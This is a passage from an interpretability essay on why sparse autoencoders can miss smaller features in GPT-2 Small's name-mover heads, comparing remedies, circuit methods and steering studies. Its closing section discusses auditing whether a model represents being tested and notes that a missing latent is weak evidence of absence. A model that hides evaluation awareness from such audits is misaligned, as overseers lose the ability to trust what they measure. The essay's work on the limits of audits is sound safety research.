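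### Training on a narrower domain

Training only on text from one domain doesn't prevent occlusion. SAEs trained on IOI prompts handle the circuit better than those trained on web text, but they are the ones that miss S names in L10H0. Narrowing the domain makes its concepts more frequent without changing their magnitudes. In the savings formula, the higher frequency multiplies the savings for both names by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

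Choosing the training data more selectively might work better. If Mary is the answer in every training prompt, the vector for her name is constant, so the decoder offset can absorb it. The SAE then needs no latents for IO, and other IO names no longer interfere with S.

This wouldn't require labels, because the larger concept already has clean latents. We could train one SAE as usual, collect the activations on which its latent for Mary fires, and train a second SAE on those. The second SAE's latents for S might fire wrongly on prompts with answers other than Mary, since it wouldn't have been trained on them. This probably wouldn't bring back every S name either, since most stayed missing even after complete subtraction of the IO vectors, though that test used untuned settings.

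### A second SAE on the error term

Another option is to train a second SAE on the first one's error term. Suppose the first SAE has latents only for IO names and λ is 1. On a prompt with Mary and John, the error term contains John's whole vector, of length 2.3, and the 0.5 of Mary's vector that shrinkage leaves behind. In the second SAE, a latent for John reduces the loss by 3.24, while a latent for the rest of Mary doesn't reduce it at all, because a length of 0.5 is exactly at the threshold. John is now the larger feature, and Mary interferes much less. In the best case, about 15% of IO names have no latent in the first SAE, and these would still be in the error term at full length.

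A second SAE is less likely to help if the S names share latents in the first SAE. In the two-dimensional example, a latent halfway between John and Tom leaves error terms of (−0.6, 0.2) for John and (0.6, −0.2) for Tom, each only 0.63 long. At λ = 1, adding a latent for one of them reduces the loss by less than 0.02, so the second SAE would need a much weaker penalty. Its latents would also mean "John rather than Tom" instead of "John", so we would have to read them together with the shared latent. Searching the first SAE for latents that match groups of names shows whether the names share latents.

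No published study seems to have tested this method on an occluded concept. Testing it on L10H0 would take one more training run and a count of the S names.

### Nested groups and step-by-step inference

Costa and Tolooshams note that the training objective of Matryoshka SAEs is designed to address absorption. Their latents form nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. A small inner group has no room for very specific latents, so it has to represent general features without them. According to Sarawatula and Klindt, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on several of SAEBench's interpretability measures but reconstructed activations less well at a given sparsity.

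Nesting doesn't obviously help a smaller feature and may hurt it. Suppose the inner group has 216 latents, enough for the names in one role, and the SAE has no L1 penalty. A latent in the inner group reduces the loss twice, because it contributes to both its own group's reconstruction and the whole SAE's. Training should therefore fill the inner group with latents for IO names, each of which reduces the loss by 2 × 6.76, or 13.52, when it fires. A latent for an S name in the outer group reduces the loss by 5.29, so the ratio between the larger feature's reduction and the smaller one's doubles from 1.28 to 2.56. An inner group of 432 latents would have room for both roles, but in the L10H0 grid even SAEs with more than twice that many latents failed to learn most S names.

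Matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm, changes how the SAE computes its latents. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. An SAE that uses it can explain away a larger feature, which an ordinary encoder can't do. Costa and Tolooshams describe 2025 work by Costa and colleagues as changing inference in this way so that concepts that are active together become orthogonal. That work addresses interference rather than a difference in magnitude.

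In the earlier example where Mary's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with John's, subtracting Mary's vector removes the false signal for John on prompts without him. Matching pursuit can also separate the two names when both are present. It first measures 3.75 along Mary's direction and 3.6 along John's, so it selects Mary. It then subtracts too much, but John still measures about 1.7 in the next step. Refitting both values together gives the correct 2.6 and 2.3. The method would also stop latents for names similar to Mary's from pushing John's out of the top $k$, because they would no longer respond after her vector is subtracted.

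Matching pursuit takes the strongest match first, so it still misses the smaller feature if it runs for too few steps. It also needs a decoder vector for John. Replacing the encoder of a finished SAE wouldn't add one, so the SAE has to train with matching pursuit from the start. Matching pursuit then has to search through all the latents once for each active latent, whereas an ordinary encoder computes them in one pass. There seems to be no published test of matching pursuit on L10H0, although interference is one of the main candidate explanations for the missing names there.

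### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Direct evidence on occlusion | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | The penalty no longer shrinks latent values | None; good edits of IO and Pos, no reported count for S | Still favours pair latents |
| TopK SAE | A fixed L0 replaces the penalty | None; good edits of IO and Pos, no reported count for S | The smaller feature can miss the top $k$ |
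| End-to-end SAE | The loss compares predictions instead of activations | None | 2–3.5 times the training time; unnatural pathways; effects that cancel |
| Gradient SAE | Influence on the output affects which latents fire | None | Needs gradients from the model; the error still favours length |
| Whitening | The scale of each direction | None | Lower explained variance; latents for noise |
| Narrow domain | The frequency of concepts | Negative: S names are missing in SAEs trained on IOI prompts | Latents may not suit other text |
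| SAE on the error term | The second SAE trains without most of the larger feature | None | A second training run; little help if S names share latents |
| Matryoshka SAE | Small groups of latents must reconstruct alone | None | More hedging; may favour larger features |
| Matching pursuit | The encoder subtracts each feature it finds | None | One search per active latent |

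## What can be read off a model's computation when features may be hidden?

Researchers who use an SAE to explain a model have to allow for concepts that the SAE failed to capture. The name mover heads in GPT-2 Small show how these gaps can distort an explanation, because we can check the explanation against vectors computed from labelled prompts.

### An explanation with two names missing

Besides the SAEs for IOI prompts, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on web text for the heads in the circuit, then examined the latents that fire on IOI prompts. The name movers' queries seemed to contain only Pos latents. The keys had latents for position and for combinations of a name and a position. The values, which are the vectors a head copies from the tokens it attends to, mostly had latents for names. They took this as a hint that the query carries the position of the repeated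 name, the keys match it, and attention shifts to the other name, which the head copies.

This explanation is coherent and partly right, but it leaves out both names in L10H0's query. The head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key vectors. In L10H0, the IO pair lowers the score of Mary's token, the S pair lowers the score of John's, and the Pos pair distinguishes the two tokens.

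As an invented example, suppose that Pos adds 1 to Mary's score and subtracts 1 from John's, and that each name pair subtracts 1 from the score of its own token. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so we can calculate how the head divides its attention between the two names.

| Concepts counted in the query | Mary's score | John's score | Mary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO, S and Pos | 0 | −2 | 88% |
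| Pos only | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| IO and Pos | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| S and Pos | 1 | −2 | 95% |

The Pos-only explanation gets the split exactly right, because the two missing terms cancel. An analyst who checked only the split on ordinary prompts would find nothing wrong. The mistake appears when we remove S from the real query, which lowers Mary's share from 88% to 73%, while the explanation predicts no change. The explanation also overestimates the total attention on the names. If a third token has a score of 0, Mary's real share is 47%, but the explanation predicts 67%.

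An SAE trained on IOI prompts would lead to a different mistake. It has latents for most IO names and for fragments of Pos, but for few S names. An analyst who computed the attention scores from these latents would get 73% for Mary's share, which is further from the truth than if both names were missing. So an SAE that finds one more concept can produce a worse explanation. An analyst who only read the latents' labels might also get the sign of IO wrong, since a query containing "Mary" looks like a search for Mary.

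Only the SAEs trained on IOI prompts show occlusion in the strict sense. The SAEs trained on web text have no latents for either name, perhaps because any particular name is rare in that data.

Missing latents also hide connections between heads. Makelov and colleagues traced where the query's vectors come from by treating the normalisation step before layer 10 as multiplication by a constant, averaged over many prompts. The query is then approximately a sum of contributions from earlier heads, and each contribution splits into parts for IO, S and Pos. The IO part comes from the name movers in layer 9. Without IO latents, an analyst would have no reason to look for this connection.

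### What a latent's presence, absence and size tell us

If a latent fires and changing it alters the output as its label predicts, we can reasonably infer that the model uses the concept. Occlusion mostly doesn't undermine this inference. Makelov and colleagues ran such a test on the outputs of the name movers, which carry the answer. They changed only the latents that matched some description with an F1 score of at least 0.6, replacing their values with those from a prompt with a different answer. The model usually predicted the other prompt's answer.

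This worked much less well with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, which leave fewer latents to replace. When they kept only the latents above 0.8 and replaced all the others, the model still predicted the old answer. Both tests combine well-matched latents from one prompt with the remaining latents from another, so the difference presumably comes from the rest of the model, which still ran on the original prompt and favoured its answer. How strong the result looks therefore depends on what the experimenter leaves unchanged. Even a clear success shows only that the concept is one of those in use, so a successful test of Pos in L10H0 wouldn't show that Pos is the whole explanation.

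Occlusion does the most damage when we infer from a missing latent that the concept is missing. How much damage depends on the SAE's hit rate $h$, the share of concepts present in the activation that get a latent. Let $p$ be the probability we gave to the concept's presence before looking. If absent concepts never have latents, then after finding none the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)} .$$

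In the best SAE of the L10H0 grid, the hit rate $h$ is 0.85 for IO names and 0.10 for S names. A missing latent therefore lowers the probability that the name is present from 50% to 13% for an IO name, but only to 47% for an S name. An analyst who measured the hit rate on IO names and applied it to S names would be far too confident that an S name was absent.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE has built-in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions influence which concepts the SAE can detect. A hit rate measured with one type of SAE may therefore not apply to another.

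A small feature can affect the output more than a large one, so inferring importance from a latent's size would be a mistake even without occlusion. If larger features are more likely to get latents, occlusion makes this mistake harder to notice. Measuring every latent's effect on the output would correct the ranking of existing latents, but it would still miss small, important concepts that have no latent.

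### Error nodes in circuits

Some methods keep the error term in the explanation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build a graph of the model's computation in which every latent is a node and so is every error term. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure $m$ of the output, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ from patching that node alone. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

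$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) .$$

Where this estimate is poor, they average the gradient over ten points between the two values. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" checks a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. On subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 100 features in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B preserved most of the performance. Circuits made of single neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to preserve half.

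But an error node counts as one node even though it holds everything the SAE missed at that point in the model. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could do, so the latents there had clearly missed information the model needs. Removing those in the attention layers and in the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) did less harm.

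We can't use this to calculate what percentage of the computation ran through the error terms. Removing a few nodes from the circuit also destroyed the model's performance, even with every error term in place. Both the latents and the error terms were necessary, so their contributions don't add up to 100%.

Circuits small enough to read explain less of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues chose circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. The procedure is understandable, with some latents detecting whether the main subject is singular or plural and others carrying this information past the end of the clause in between. But each circuit preserves only about 21% of the model's performance. A concept could be missing from these circuits because it is occluded or because its effect fell below the threshold for inclusion.

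An error node with a large effect shows that something is missing but not what it is, because the node is a single vector containing parts of many concepts. If the two prompts differ only in the repeated name, a large effect points to S, as it does when swapping error terms, but someone has to think of that comparison first.

The effects attributed to latents can also be misleading. In the two-dimensional example from the start, suppose the SAE has only a latent for Mary, which reads and writes the first coordinate. Replacing John with Tom changes the activation from (3, 2) to (4.2, 1.6). If the output rises by 0.5 per unit of the first coordinate and by 1 per unit of the second, the graph shows an effect of +0.6 for Mary's latent and −0.4 for the error node. These add up to the correct total, 0.2, but the graph attributes an effect of the repeated name to Mary's latent, even though Mary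 is the answer in both prompts.

Anthropic's attribution graphs also have error nodes. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, introduced these graphs and demonstrated them on an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses its latents to predict the MLPs' outputs. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs by measuring the direct effect of each active latent, error node and input token on the other latents and on the output.

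According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the work, the largest transcoder version predicts the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. This measures how well the replacement matches the original model overall, not how much of the effect runs through error nodes in a typical graph.

The same summary notes that the method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph treats where each head attends as fixed. For an IOI prompt, the graph could show that a name mover copied "Mary" to the output, but not that IO, S and Pos in the query determined where the head attended. It would have no error node for a concept missing from the query, because it doesn't explain the query.

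### Are readable latents useful?

An SAE whose latents are easy to interpret might still be a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

In the interpretability test, a language model described each latent from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. In the usefulness test, the latent's decoder vector was added to the activations of the model being studied while it answered instructions, a technique called steering. A language model then rated how well the answers expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

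The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 at the sparsest setting, with about 50 active latents, and −0.22 with about 520. Each setting had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents that, when amplified, strongly change the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Steering scores were about 53% higher on average than with the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. Some of that fall may come from the selection itself, since keeping only strong latents leaves less variation in steering.

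Like the sensitivity test, both scores start from latents the SAE already has, so neither can detect occlusion. Steering tests whether a vector can push the model towards a concept, not whether the model normally uses that vector.

AION-1, an astronomy model, provides a test with a known concept. It estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved the mark by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged. The brightness estimate typically changed by 79%. He then tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the model's internal activations.

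One candidate vector was the mean activation with the correct map minus the mean with the displaced one, similar to the difference between two vectors in a supervised dictionary. Others came from latents that fired more often with the correct map, taken from 15 SAEs. All vectors had the same length. The table shows how much of the lost estimate each method restored.

| Source of the vector | Share restored |
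|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Latents of the 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

Every SAE did better than the random direction, so all of them had learned something about the map. But 13 of the 15 did worse than simply subtracting averages. Results varied a lot with the random seed, and three SAEs with the same size and sparsity but different seeds restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Reconstruction quality did not predict how much an SAE restored. The SAE with the smallest error restored 53.5%, while the one that restored the most had nearly three times as much unexplained variance.

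Kendiukhov studied only one model, in a single-author preprint, and didn't test whether a larger concept was hiding the map. Even so, the differences between seeds are a reason to train several SAEs before concluding that a concept lacks a good latent.

### What SAEs are for

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for using SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. The paper uses this distinction to explain why some studies of SAEs report success and others failure.

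Occlusion supports the first half of this view. Once someone suspects that L10H0 uses the repeated name, they can compute its vectors directly from labelled prompts, and the SAE's missing latents no longer matter. Occlusion also limits the second half, because someone who didn't already suspect S wouldn't have discovered it from these SAEs and couldn't have told from the list of latents that it was incomplete. This is less serious when the aim is generating hypotheses, since a list of ten good candidates is still useful if it omits an eleventh.

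In an exchange on X that Marks copied to LessWrong, another researcher says the early hope was that SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break an activation down completely. Finding unknown concepts still looks promising to that researcher, but it is a weaker claim. Marks disputes that sparse probing, which classifies texts from a few latents, tests whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. The L10H0 result counts against a complete breakdown regardless of who is right about sparse probing.

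A second position is that researchers should use probes or other supervised methods whenever they know which concept they are looking for. The astronomy result and the supervised dictionary for IOI both support this. But supervised methods need data that separates the concept from others, which may not exist.

Marks and colleagues studied a case of this kind, a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so a probe trained on those labels couldn't have separated the two. A person inspected the latents that influenced the classifier, and switching off those irrelevant to profession made it generalise better. So SAEs can help us act on a known concept when its labels are confounded. Occlusion would weaken this method without warning, because if gender had a smaller vector than profession and no clean latents, the person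 would have no gender latents to switch off.

Better training might make these compromises unnecessary. The good edits made with newer types of SAE are some evidence for this, but nobody has reported whether those SAEs recover the S names. If Hindupur and colleagues are right that every type of SAE has its own blind spots, a better SAE might miss different concepts rather than fewer. Comparing several types on the same activations would then be safer than relying on the best one.

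### Using a missing latent to clear a model

*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, is the conference version of the argument for discovery and includes auditing and safety among the uses of SAEs. How occlusion affects an audit depends on what the auditor finds. An auditor might want to know whether a model represents the idea that it is being tested. If a latent for this idea fires during an evaluation and changing it alters the model's behaviour, the finding holds even if the SAE missed many other concepts. If no such latent fires, the auditor needs to know the hit rate before drawing a conclusion.

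The auditor could estimate the hit rate using control concepts that labelled prompts show to be present in the same activations. The controls would have to resemble the suspected concept in frequency and magnitude, since IO names would have been a poor guide to S names. But measuring the suspected concept's magnitude takes labelled examples, and with those the auditor could train a probe instead of relying on a missing latent. Without them, the cautious choice is to use the hit rate for the lowest-magnitude controls that the model demonstrably uses. If that rate is as low as it was for S, finding no latent is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.
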